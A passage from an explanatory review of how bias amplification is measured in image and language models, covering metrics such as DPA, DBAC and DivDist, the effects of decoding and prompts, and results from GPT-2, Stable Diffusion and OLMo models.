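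DPA and the directional count define an unbiased dataset differently. Tokas and colleagues give the example of 200 men and 100 women applying for jobs, with 50 men and 25 women hired. The hiring rate is 25% for both, so the data are unbiased under the directional count but biased under DPA, which requires every combination of gender and outcome to be equally common. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional count for cases like this. The same difficulty would arise in most text collections, because they rarely mention men and women equally often.

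DPA also depends less on the choice of classifier. Tokas and colleagues varied the size of the classifier on artificial data and on imSitu, and found that scores based on relative change were much steadier than scores based on subtraction. If a better classifier multiplies both values of Ψ by the same factor, the factor cancels out. Division can't fix a change of sign like NIC's, however, because dividing by a positive number keeps the sign the same.

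### Direction in captions

Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring directional bias amplification in image captions using predictability*, adapted this approach to sentences. They called the measure DPAC and renamed it DBAC in a later version of the paper, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*. The first version defines it as follows:

```
gender → object:   Ψ = average of  P(g | caption without gender words) × P(o) / P(g)
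object → gender:   Ψ = average of  P(o | caption without object words) × P(g) / P(o)

DPAC = (Ψ_model − Ψ_human) / (Ψ_model + Ψ_human)
```

The first probability in each line comes from a classifier. P(o) and P(g) are the proportions of captions with a given object or gender. For the model's captions, the formula multiplies by the proportion in the model's output and divides by the proportion in the human captions.

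The fractions come from Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability. If o is "guitar" and g is "man", the rule is:

```
P(guitar | man) = P(man | guitar) × P(guitar) / P(man)
```

The classifier estimates the probability of "man" given the whole caption, not P(man | guitar). Nair and colleagues treat the two as approximately equal because they assume the object is the only significant source of bias in the sentence. This assumption removes part of the reason for using a whole-text measure. In "a person in a dress playing the guitar", for example, the formula would attribute the effect of the dress to the guitar.

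The approximation can also produce impossible values in the other direction. Suppose guitars appear in 1% of captions and half the captions are about men. Given "he is playing the" followed by a hidden word, a classifier might assign "guitar" a probability of .20. The estimated share of guitar captions that are about men is then .20 × .50 / .01 = 10, but a share can't exceed 1. Rare objects could therefore dominate the average.

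Nair and colleagues also change how LIC handles words that the model never uses. LIC replaces them all with the same placeholder, so "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can become identical. Nair and colleagues instead substitute the closest word in the model's vocabulary, such as "wheel" for "tire". Across 13 captioning models, this raised LIC's average score for human captions from .669 to .697. LIC subtracts that score from the score for the model's captions, so the old method made amplification look larger than it was. However, the new method finds the closest word with word embeddings, which may themselves contain gender bias.

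In the later version, gender influenced objects less in the captions of all 13 models than in the human captions, while objects influenced gender more in the captions of eight. On a scale of −100 to 100, Equalizer slightly lowered the amplification score for the influence of objects on gender, from 27.4 to 25.5. But it raised the score for the influence of gender on objects from −43.7 to −8.9, undoing most of the reduction in the basic model.

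Three of the 13 models (LLaVA, BakLLaVA and Florence) were not trained on the MS-COCO captions, so comparing their output with MS-COCO doesn't measure whether they amplify bias in their own training data. They had the three lowest gender → object scores, between −57.9 and −76.1, which may reflect a different writing style or choice of objects to mention.

DBAC depended less on the encoder than LIC did. Nair and colleagues calculated each metric's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across six encoders trained from scratch. It was 84% lower for DBAC on average, but this probably exaggerates the improvement, because the coefficient becomes enormous when the mean is close to zero. For OSCAR, it was 32.5 with LIC and 0.20 with DBAC. DBAC still varied greatly with the encoder for one model, ViT-GPT2, where the standard deviation was 89% of the mean.

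### Comparing distributions

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) still rely on counting, but they specify how to count and what to compare the counts with. They define bias as the distance between observed associations and a stated reference distribution, and argue that a score has no clear meaning without such a reference.

Their framework, DivDist (short for "divergence between distributions"), has three steps:

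```
1. s_j  = strength of association between the item and group j
2. p_j  = s_j / Σ s_k                  summing over every group k
3. bias = Σ | p_j − r_j |              summing over every group j
```

Here r is the reference distribution. Suppose a model writes 100 passages about scientists, 30 about women and 70 about men. Compared with an equal split, the bias is |.3 − .5| + |.7 − .5|, or .4. If women were 20% of the scientists in the training data, the bias relative to those data is .2. Women are underrepresented compared with an equal split but overrepresented compared with the training data. The formula gives a positive number in both cases, so the researcher has to record the direction separately.

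With two genders and the training data as the reference, the DivDist score is always twice the size of the 2017 difference. For cooking, women's share rises from .66 to .84, so the score is .36. DivDist therefore extends the 2017 measure to more groups and other references but doesn't correct for base rates.

The main gain is in the first step, where s can come from different kinds of material:

- **Text.** Count the three-sentence passages in which the item is associated with a group. People can judge each passage, or a program can look for gendered words and discard passages that mention more than one gender.
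- **Word embeddings.** Measure how similar the numerical representation of the item is to that of the gendered words.
- **Contextual representations.** These are the numbers a model produces for a word in a particular passage. A simple classifier, called a probe, learns from human judgements to predict from these numbers which gender the word is associated with.

The automatic count for text would discard both of the invented sentences about the surgeon and the nurse, but human readers would tell them apart. The version that uses human readers can therefore handle pronouns, negation and paraphrase, though it is much slower.

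### Tests of DivDist

Bommasani and Liang checked their measures against eight criteria from the social sciences for validity and reliability. For text, the most relevant test compared the automatic count with human judgements for eight professions in English Wikipedia. The two rankings of the professions were very similar, with a rank correlation of .90 (1 would mean the same order). Five language researchers also judged 40 passages separately and mostly agreed, with a score of .79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

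The two methods can rank professions similarly but differ on the size of the gender skew. Women's share for "nurse" was .373 above an equal split according to the human judgements, but only .097 above according to the automatic count. For "carpenter", it was .500 below according to the human judgements and .368 below according to the count. The count is therefore reasonable for ranking these professions, but a poor substitute for human judgement when the size of a change matters.

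For word embeddings, DivDist scores followed changes in US employment over the twentieth century with a rank correlation of .83, the highest of the measures tested. Across 104 professions in 2010, the correlation was .42, compared with .51, .55 and .63 for three older measures. None of these tests used text with a known amount of added bias, so they don't show how accurately DivDist measures amplification.

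### Hidden bias in GPT-2

Bommasani and Liang then applied DivDist to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They compared its training text, its internal representations of that text, and 250,000 samples of text it generated. In the conference version of their paper (2024), they explain that they knew of no other model with public training data, public weights (the numbers a model learns) and a large public collection of samples. The model generated the samples without a prompt, drawing each word according to its unaltered probabilities.

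They conclude that the internal representations amplified gender bias, but that much of this did not appear in the samples, which were marginally less biased than the training text. Their results for the eight professions are:

| Profession | Change from training text to representations | Change from training text to samples |
|---|---|---|
| carpenter | +.176 | +.010 |
| dancer | +.063 | −.080 |
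| librarian | +.127 | −.019 |
| nurse | +.017 | −.119 |
| pilot | −.063 | +.003 |
| soldier | −.041 | +.049 |
| businessman | −.021 | +.044 |
| businesswoman | +.118 | +.032 |

The paper doesn't state what a positive number means in these results. In an earlier table, positive numbers show a lean towards women. If the same is true here, the representations strengthened the stereotypical lean for six of seven professions, and the samples weakened it for six. (Librarian is left out because it leans towards men in Wikipedia and towards women in US employment.) If a positive number means a stronger bias in either direction, both columns have five rises and three falls. The averages would be +.047 and −.010, so the conclusion would depend on a few large changes.

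A further problem with the finding about the representations is that Bommasani and Liang scored the training text with the automatic count but the representations with a probe trained on human judgements. For nurses in Wikipedia, human judgement and the count differed by .276 on the same text. The change of method could therefore produce differences as large as those in the first column even if GPT-2 had added no bias.

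The comparison between training text and samples is sounder because it uses the same counting method for both. It is evidence against the common assumption that training a language model always amplifies bias. But it covers only eight professions in one model from 2019, and the paper gives no error bars for the changes.

Hidden bias, if it exists, may still matter. Bommasani and Liang point out that developers often train a model further for a new task, and that an association absent from the text it usually generates could then affect its behaviour. A measure that uses only generated text would miss such an association.

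### What a general metric would need

The classifier-based measures come closest to scoring a text as a whole, but researchers developed them on image labels and captions, where the task is easier because each image has a separate record of the person's gender, and people and models describe the same scene. A language model's output comes with no such record and no human description of the same scene. Researchers would have to determine gender from the same words they then hide from the classifier, which excludes passages about several people or about someone whose gender is never mentioned.

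The length of a passage would also affect the result. In the example with ten words that each belong to women 55% of the time, the probability for the whole passage was .88. With twenty such words it would be .98, although no word has a stronger lean. A model that writes longer passages than those in its training data could therefore appear to amplify bias.

A fair test could start with passages from a model's training text that are each about one person. Researchers would give the model the opening of each passage, cut its continuation to the length of the original, and hide the gender words in both. If a classifier could guess gender more accurately from the model's continuations than from the originals, the model would have strengthened the differences between women and men. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several classifiers, including strong ones, because of what happened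 to NIC's score. They would also need to check that the model hadn't memorised the passages.

Even then, the result would be a single number. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that DPA can't score a specific pairing of gender and activity, so a rise for women and cooking can cancel out a fall for men and gardening. Hirota and colleagues partly address this by showing how much each word contributed to a caption's score.

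DivDist has the opposite strengths. It gives a separate result for each profession and can use any reference, which has made it easier to apply to ordinary generated text. HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models, adopted it as the default bias measure and had applied it to more than 30 models by 2022. Many developers don't publish their training data, so the reference for their models has to be something else, such as an equal split. The score then measures bias in the output but not amplification.

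DivDist with human judgements instead of word searches is also the most direct answer to Stańczak's objection, because it keeps the logic of the 2017 formula and changes only the counting method. A current language model could judge far more passages than people can, but researchers would have to check that its mistakes aren't skewed towards one gender. Stańczak doubts that any single metric is enough and recommends using several. A study could first use a classifier to test whether a model's writing separates women and men more than its training text did, then use judgements of individual passages to show which associations changed.

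## How decoding and prompts change the result

Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. Suppose that after a certain opening, the next word is "he" 60% of the time and "she" 40%. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average penalty is:

```
average loss = −[ .6 × log q + .4 × log(1 − q) ]
```

The training penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match its data, so a model that exaggerated a 60/40 split to 70/30 would do worse in training. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) ask why a model that learns to fit its data should intensify the biases in them. Some of the amplification comes from the rule that picks words from the model's probabilities and from the prompts researchers use, rather than from the probabilities themselves.

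### From probabilities to words

Decoding turns a language model's word probabilities into text. Plain sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so a model that gives "he" a 60% probability writes it in about 60 of every 100 continuations.

Many systems adjust the probabilities first. A setting called temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two words, the effect on the odds is:

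```
new odds of "he" against "she" = (old odds)^(1/T)
```

At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 1.5 in favor of "he" (a 60/40 split) become 1.5², or 2.25, which is a split of about 69/31. A temperature of 2 narrows the split to about 55/45. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so it writes "he" every time.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least p, then samples only from those words. With p at .9, a 60/40 split between "he" and "she" stays the same, because it takes both words to reach .9. With a 95/5 split, "he" reaches .9 alone, so "she" is never sampled.

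| Split in the model | Plain sampling | Temperature .5 | Top-p at .9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 60/40 | 100/0 |
| 75/25 | 75/25 | 90/10 | 75/25 | 100/0 |
| 95/5 | 95/5 | 99.7/0.3 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

If the 60/40 split matched the training data, the 2017 formula would give the same model a bias amplification of zero, .09 or .40, depending on the decoding rule. A temperature of .4 alone would raise a share of .66 to .84, the figures in the cooking example, even if the model had learned the training share correctly.

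These calculations assume a single choice between two words. In real text, many other words could come next, and top-p sampling depends on their probabilities too. If "he" has a probability of .19 and "she" .01, the split between them is still 95/5, but with a top-p threshold of .9, "she" can be sampled as long as the probabilities of all the more likely words add up to less than the threshold.

Gender can also enter a text through words other than pronouns, such as names. Greedy decoding and low temperatures favour the most likely word, which may not belong to the more likely gender. Suppose a story can open with "She" (.40), "He" (.35) or "James" (.25). Under plain sampling, 60% of the stories are about men. Greedy decoding always picks "She", so every main character is a woman, and a temperature of .5 raises women's share from 40% to 46%.

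Earlier sentences may also reveal the person's gender. If they do so in half the passages about each gender, greedy decoding chooses the correct pronoun in those passages and "he" in all the others, which turns a 60/40 split between "he" and "she" into 80/20 instead of 100/0.

### Tests of decoding

Experiments show that decoding affects measured bias, but they differ on the direction. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) compared decoding settings for GPT-2 and found disproportionately high bias ratios with greedy decoding, which is consistent with the arithmetic. The greedy result rests on less text, because that setting used only one continuation per prompt. The ratio also rose and fell with continuation length and was lowest at 40 tokens.

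*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reports nearly the reverse. Beam search, which looks for the most likely whole sequence of words, had the lowest score for gendered co-occurrences. Greedy decoding came next, followed by top-k sampling (which draws from the k most likely words) and top-p sampling. Text variety increased in the same order, with beam search the most repetitive. Varied text contains more rare words, which tend to get extreme co-occurrence scores by chance, so noise may explain some of this ranking.

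*An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that fairness between demographic groups changed significantly with temperature, top-k and top-p settings. It also found that settings with more diverse output gave more negative text. The study measured sentiment and how favourably a text portrays people, so it doesn't show how often a model writes "she".

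Temperature has little effect when a model is already almost certain. If one answer has a 99% probability, changing the temperature can raise it by at most one percentage point. This may be why *SPAGBias* (2026), which tests the genders that models associate with places, found a limited effect in most models. The exception was Deepseek-llm-7b-chat, which sometimes gave answers about a man and a woman nearly the same probability. In those cases, low temperature widened the gap between them.

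Plain sampling reproduces the model's probabilities, but those may differ greatly from the split a researcher expects. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 attempts. For some targets, the gap between the top two answers was so wide that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2. Base models came closer to the requested splits than their instruction-tuned versions. Although the test used splits stated in the prompt rather than learned from text, it shows that a temperature of 1 does not guarantee varied output.

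Decoding can have a much larger effect in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, LLaDA, in *Who Gets Unmasked?* By default, LLaDA draws a candidate word for every blank, keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities, and draws the others again later. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, a drawn "she" is less likely to be kept. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the likelier word by about 2.3, which would lower the probability of "she" from 40% to 22%.

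One study generated stories about people in 60 occupations and compared the main characters' genders with the model's own probabilities. On a log-odds scale, differences between occupations in women's share were 1.80 times as large in the stories as in the model's probabilities. Sampling that followed those probabilities would give a ratio of 1. Some of the excess came from using a temperature of 0.5 and top-p sampling, since the ratio was still 1.53 when the choice of which blank to fill no longer depended on the word drawn for it.

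The model gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but only 21% of the stories had one, reversing the association rather than amplifying it. Filling in the most certain words first tended to produce a male-leaning context before the first pronoun, which shifted stories towards men. Filling in more words at each step increased this shift. For occupations that the model treated as nearly balanced, men's share of main characters rose from 55% with one word per step to 80% with four.

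The effect of greedy decoding can be small in models that write one word after another, as most chatbots do. In Qwen2.5, one such model, Che and colleagues found that it raised women's overall share of main characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. That share combines all the occupations, so larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports that higher temperatures lowered the odds of a female character in OLMo 3.

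### Why guessing the majority pays

Greedy decoding makes a language model behave like a classifier, which gives one answer for each input. When the input doesn't indicate the right answer, the most accurate choice is the majority one. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, compare this strategy with sampling. In their example, pictures of female healthcare workers could show either nurses or doctors, and the training data contain twice as many nurses. A classifier that labels all of them "nurse" is right 67% of the time. One that labels a random two thirds as nurses preserves the original ratio but is right only 56% of the time.

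In the simplest case, the input either settles the person's gender or contains no information about it. If u is the proportion of inputs without information and p is the majority's share, then:

```
bias amplification = u × (1 − p)
```

For cooking, amplification was .18 and 1 − p is .34, so just over half of the pictures would have to be uninformative. The formula also predicts that amplification is largest for slightly biased verbs, whereas Zhao and colleagues found more of it for strongly biased ones. This is probably because many pictures contain weak clues, which overturn the majority guess less often when the majority is large. For example, a clue that doubles the odds of "man" is enough to change the label for an activity that is 60% female, but not for one that is 80% female.

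Taori and Hashimoto found strong amplification on imSitu, the collection of labelled activities used in 2017. For activities in which women were 60% to 80% of the people, women's average share was 70% in the data and 90% in the model's labels. For activities that leaned towards men, the labels were more male than the data. They then repeatedly retrained the model on a growing dataset that included its own labels. After 16 rounds, it labelled at least 95% of the people in the female-leaning activities as women.

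Not every classifier exaggerates the majority. In another experiment, half of the training images showed dogs, and the share of images that the model labelled "dog" rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to a tendency of networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly to behave as if they copied the label of a similar training example. Such networks therefore label ambiguous images in roughly the same proportions as the data. There were probably also few ambiguous images, since the network was 94% accurate on the standard version of the task.

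Researchers trained GPT-2 to complete sentences and compared two decoding methods. Its completions contained an average of 0.4 quotation marks with top-p sampling and 2.5 with beam search, which approximates the most likely completion. After five times as many passes through the training data, the beam-search output became much more like the top-p output. Fitting the data closely can therefore offset some of the effect of decoding, but the experiment measured repetition and toxicity, not gender.

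About a third of the amplification that Jia and colleagues measured was already present in the model's probabilities, so guessing the majority gender doesn't explain all of it. That third must arise during training.

### Controlled tests of training

Hall and colleagues looked for causes of amplification by changing one condition at a time, using the artificial groups of inverted and ordinary images described earlier. Amplification increased as the training data became more biased, until the bias was nearly complete.

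The smallest and largest networks amplified bias more than those in between. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to recognise, here the inversion, while a large one can recognise both the category and the group and uses the group to become more confident. A penalty on large parameter values also produced the least amplification at an intermediate strength. That strength was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so developers may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification.

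Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the models memorised accidental details instead of learning the general bias. Overconfidence, where a model is right less often than its probabilities imply, was only weakly related to amplification.

Amplification was strongest early in training, fell as the models learned to recognise the categories, and rose slightly near the end. When the researchers swapped the roles of group and category, the models weakened the bias in the early stages instead. The researchers then blended pairs of pictures, one showing the group and the other the category, and found that amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to see than the category.

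A neutral prompt for a language model resembles the extreme version of that test. "The nurse said that" states an occupation but gives no direct evidence of gender, so the model can rely only on the association between occupation and gender. The comparison is loose because Hall and colleagues studied image classifiers with two categories and two groups, and they call for separate work on language models.

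Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approach the question mathematically, but with a different definition. They train one model on two groups together and another model on each group separately, then compare the gaps in error:

```
amplification = gap in error between groups, one shared model
                ÷ gap in error between groups, separate models
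```

A result above 1 counts as amplification. For a simplified kind of network, the theory predicts that amplification can occur even if the groups are the same size and no misleading feature is linked to either. In one set of calculations, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, and amplified it more as training continued, while smaller models generally reduced it.

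The theory agrees with Hall and colleagues that training length and the parameter penalty matter, and that each may have a best value. They disagree about small models and early training, where Hall and colleagues found strong amplification and the theory predicts almost none. This isn't a direct contradiction, because a model can make as many errors for women as for men and still exaggerate which gender goes with which job.

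### Prompts that don't match the training data

The 2017 measure assumes that the training and evaluation sets are similar, and Seshadri and colleagues showed how much can go wrong when they differ. They studied Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, and LAION, the public collection of captioned web images it was trained on. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used a program to classify the gender of the person in each generated image and in a sample of 500 training images whose captions named the occupation.

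Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated images. Across occupations and prompts, the average amplification was 12.57 percentage points. This average leaves out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated images. The 2017 formula would have counted many of these as reductions.

The captions, however, differ from the prompts. Nearly 60% of them state gender explicitly, and people mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for men. If 20 of 100 such images showed women and 80 showed men, removing the captions that state gender would leave about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share would fall from 20% to about 10%. A model that had learned both kinds of caption perfectly would therefore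 show women in about 10% of its images when the prompt didn't mention gender.

This explains the result for engineers. Women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions stated gender, but 10% in the other training images and in the generated images.

Captions and prompts also differ in meaning. A caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a company or a local association, while Stable Diffusion tended to produce heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the captions most similar to each prompt, and repeated the comparison with different sets of training images:

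| Captions of the training images | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | 4.35 |

The two adjustments together removed about two thirds of the measured amplification. When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, average amplification fell to 0.68 points. The average was this low partly because some captions state the gender, and the generated images matched it 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. It may be higher for new prompts, because the model was trained on these captions.

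The amplification that remains after both adjustments depends on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Average amplification was statistically different from zero for only two of the four prompts. Attorneys were mostly men in the portraits and mostly women in photos "at work". The matching method could also hide some bias, since the language model that selected the captions may have its own gender associations.

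Image generators have settings comparable to those used in decoding, and these could account for some of the remainder. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) changed only the settings of trained models. Raising the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt, made some models go from less biased than their training data to more biased. In portraits of lawyers generated by a later version of Stable Diffusion, the share showing the stereotypical gender ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number of steps used to produce each image.

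### Neutral prompts for language models

The same mismatch arises when researchers prompt a language model with "The engineer said that" and compare the result with every training sentence about engineers. Many of those sentences name or describe a particular person, as in "Maria Lopez, an engineer at the plant, said she had reported the fault". The pronoun in such a sentence follows from the name, so it is little evidence of which pronoun would follow a neutral opening. Thaler and colleagues counted occupations in Dolma only in sentences that contain a gendered term, and these can include phrases like "female engineer".

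Suppose a training text has 1,000 sentences that refer to an engineer as "he" or "she", with the same proportions as the image captions. In 500 of them, an earlier word reveals the engineer's gender, and 40% of these engineers are women. In the other 500, the pronoun is the first word that reveals it, and 10% are women. Overall, 25% of the engineers are women. After a neutral prompt, a model that has learned the text perfectly uses "she" 10% of the time, so the 2017 formula gives an amplification of 15 points.

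No study here has measured how often ordinary text marks the less expected gender, so the size of this effect in language models is unknown. The effect could be reversed for some occupations. Researchers can test for it by counting only training sentences in which nothing before the pronoun reveals gender, or by using openings from the training text as prompts. Trying several wordings of a prompt would show whether the result depends on one phrase, as it did for attorneys.

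Prompts and decoding can also reinforce each other. A neutral prompt leaves the model uncertain about gender, and decoding has the most influence when the model is uncertain. In the 1,000-sentence example, a temperature of .5 would cut women's share of the pronouns from 10% to 1.2%. Measured against the full training text, amplification would then be almost 24 points, even though the model's probabilities were exactly right. Amplification would be zero with plain sampling and only the 500 comparable sentences as the reference.

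## Results from language models with open training data

Measuring bias amplification requires comparing a model's output with its training data, which most developers don't publish. Without that data, researchers can still measure gender bias in a commercial chatbot's output, for example by asking it for a thousand stories about engineers and counting how many of the engineers are women.

When a model's training data is unavailable, another text collection can't replace it, because the gender proportions may differ. Suppose women are 20% of the engineers in a model's training text, and a researcher who can't see that text uses a public collection where the figure is 30%. A model that reproduced the 20% figure exactly would then appear to have amplified the bias by 10 percentage points.

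Bommasani and Liang had to use GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found its samples marginally less biased than its training text. Most of the newer evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text, the data for later tuning, and copies of the models at several stages of training.

### OLMo 7B and Dolma

Thaler and colleagues made the most extensive comparison so far, using OLMo 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and its training data, Dolma. They released a first version of the study in 2024 and published it at LREC, a conference on language resources, in May 2026.

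For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it and counted gendered words in the sentences that name the occupation. To measure gender association in the model's output, they wrote 23 prompts for each occupation: 13 neutral ("On a typical day, the [occupation]"), five flattering ("The highly capable [occupation] works") and five unflattering ("The negligent [occupation] fails at").

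The study used four decoding settings: plain sampling, sampling from the 40 most likely words, top-p sampling at 0.9, and a temperature of 0.7. Three models each produced 50 responses for each combination, a little over 3 million in all. The models were the base model, a version tuned on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and a version called Instruct, which was tuned further on pairs of better and worse answers.

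The main measure is the average distance from an equal gender split. If women are 25% or 75% of an occupation's gendered results, the distance is .25. The table also gives the average change in women's share compared with Dolma.

| Text | Average distance from an equal split | Average change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | .25 | – |
| Base model | .35 | −8.5 points |
| SFT version | .21 | +10.5 points |
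| Instruct version | .25 | +27.1 points |

The base model's output was more skewed by gender than its training text, Dolma, and occupations with few women in Dolma also had few in the output. Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplifies the bias in its data.

They also conclude that this result hardly depends on decoding or the type of prompt, which together explained less than 3% of the variance in women's share for each model. That figure doesn't rule out a sizeable effect, because most of the variance comes from differences between occupations. If women's share has a standard deviation of .20 and one of the four decoding settings lowers the share by 8 points for every occupation, that setting would explain only about 3% of the variance, even though 8 points is close to the average fall in women's share. A temperature of .7 would have about that effect on a simple 75/25 choice,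 lowering the less likely option from 25% to about 17%. The study also didn't test greedy decoding, which can have the largest effect.

### Women's share and the 2017 score

The column for women's share comes from a formula that Thaler and colleagues present as a measure of amplification. It subtracts women's share in Dolma from women's share in the output and averages the result over all occupations. The 2017 formula instead follows whichever gender held the majority in the training data. Two invented models show what difference this makes:

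| Model and occupation | Women's share, training → output | Change in women's share | 2017 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, nurse | .80 → .70 | −.10 | −.10 |
| Model A, mechanic | .20 → .10 | −.10 | +.10 |
| **Model A, average** | | **−.10** | **0** |
| Model B, nurse | .80 → .90 | +.10 | +.10 |
| Model B, mechanic | .20 → .10 | −.10 | +.10 |
| **Model B, average** | | **0** | **+.10** |

Model A lowers women's share in both jobs, but the gap between nurses and mechanics stays the same. Model B strengthens both stereotypes, which the average change in women's share does not reflect at all. The base model's −8.5 points therefore shows that women became rarer overall, but that figure alone cannot show whether the link between gender and occupation became stronger.

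The average distance from an equal split is closer to the 2017 score. For a single occupation, with b as the share of the gender that leads in the training data:

```
distance in training data = b_train − .5
distance in output        = b_output − .5      if the same gender still leads

rise in distance          = b_output − b_train = the 2017 score
```

The rise in distance from .25 to .35 means that the base model's mean bias amplification, as measured by the 2017 score, is at most .10. It is exactly .10 if no occupation changed sides and lower if any did. For example, if an occupation went from 60% men to 70% women, its distance would rise by .10, but its 2017 score would be −.30.

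Results for 22 occupational sectors provide a partial check. These are five of them:

| Sector | Distance, Dolma → base model | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | .21 → .35 | −15.7 points |
| Installation and repair | .27 → .40 | −14.1 points |
| Healthcare practitioners | .09 → .20 | −12.6 points |
| Personal care and service | .08 → .02 | −5.6 points |
| Cleaning | .02 → .04 | +2.7 points |

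In the first three sectors, the distance from balance grew by almost as much as women's share fell, as expected where men were already the majority. Personal care was associated more with women in Dolma, so a fall in women's share brought it closer to balance, which would count as a reduction in bias under the 2017 formula.

Across all 22 sectors, the average distance rises from .20 to .26, a smaller increase than for occupations. The sector figures probably pool the counts of several occupations, so male-leaning and female-leaning jobs cancel out. Cleaning, for example, has a distance of only .02, although it includes homemakers, who were 84.8% women in Dolma. Averaging the distances of the sector's four occupations would give about .09 even if the other three were perfectly balanced.

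The change in women's share gives another estimate of the base model's 2017 score. If the share fell by 8.5 points in every occupation, the score would be negative for the 28 occupations that leaned towards women in Dolma and positive for the other 192, with a mean of about .064. If the fall occurred only in the male-leaning occupations, the mean would be .085. The base model's score therefore seems likely to be between .06 and .10, if the two sets of counts are comparable.

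### Sentences and whole responses

Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in Dolma sentence by sentence, but classified each of the model's responses as a whole. They classified a response as female only if all its gendered words were female, and as male only if all were male. They discarded the other responses.

Discarding mixed responses can exaggerate a majority. Suppose each response mentions two unrelated people, and each person has a 25% chance of being a woman. Both are women in about 6% of the responses, and both are men in about 56%. Discarding the mixed responses leaves a set that is only 10% female, although women are 25% of the people mentioned in all the responses. The real effect is probably much smaller, because most gendered words in a response refer to the same person.

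The Dolma counts, by contrast, may make occupations look more balanced than they are. Like other word counts, they include gendered words that refer to someone other than the worker, whereas the prompts make the worker the main subject of the response. In Bommasani and Liang's test on Wikipedia, the automatic count understated the skew for carpenters by .13, more than the rise from .25 to .35.

Chance may also have raised the output figure, which Thaler and colleagues averaged over prompts and decoding settings. If they calculated a distance for each combination of prompt and setting before averaging, a perfectly balanced occupation with 50 usable responses per combination would still have an average distance of about .06. The mismatch described earlier also applies here, because the prompts are neutral while many Dolma sentences are about particular people whose gender is already clear.

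All of these effects could make a model that only reproduces the bias in its data appear to amplify it. Researchers could measure them by cutting passages from Dolma to the same length as the responses and classifying both with the same rule. Until someone does this, the study is good evidence that OLMo 7B learned the pattern in its data, but weaker evidence that it exaggerated it.

### What tuning did to OLMo 7B

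The Instruct version has the same average distance from an equal gender split as Dolma (.25), but it leans towards women in most occupations. In healthcare support, the distance grew from .01 in Dolma to .37 in the Instruct version. In protective service, which includes police officers and firefighters, the distance fell from .29 to zero.

Under the 2017 formula, this would count as a large reduction in bias. If women's share had risen by the average of 27.1 points in every occupation, the score would be about −.20. By the measure of distance, bias appears unchanged. The typical imbalance is as large as before but now mostly favours women, which neither number shows on its own.

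The old ranking of occupations partly remained, and the jobs most strongly associated with men changed least. Women's share rose by about 52 percentage points in the life and social sciences and 51 in architecture and engineering, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tuning data. In the examples used for supervised tuning, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male and 39% female, a more balanced split than in Dolma. In the preference data, both the preferred and the rejected answers leaned towards men, with an average imbalance of 12.8% for the preferred answers and 20.4% for the rejected ones.

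The comparison between the base model and the tuned versions is also weaker because the prompts differed. The base model completed sentences such as "The [occupation] went to", while the tuned versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". Some of the change may come from asking for a description of a person instead of a sentence completion.

### OLMo 3, stage by stage

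Gadhia and colleagues followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through three successive stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DPO uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. RLVR rewards the model when a program verifies that its answer is correct.

At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university education. The prompt didn't specify the person's gender and told the model to fill in missing details, with name, gender and ethnicity as examples. This produced 9,600 stories. Another language model labelled the main character as male, female or unstated. Its labels were correct for 90.5% of a separate set of stories in which the prompt specified the gender.

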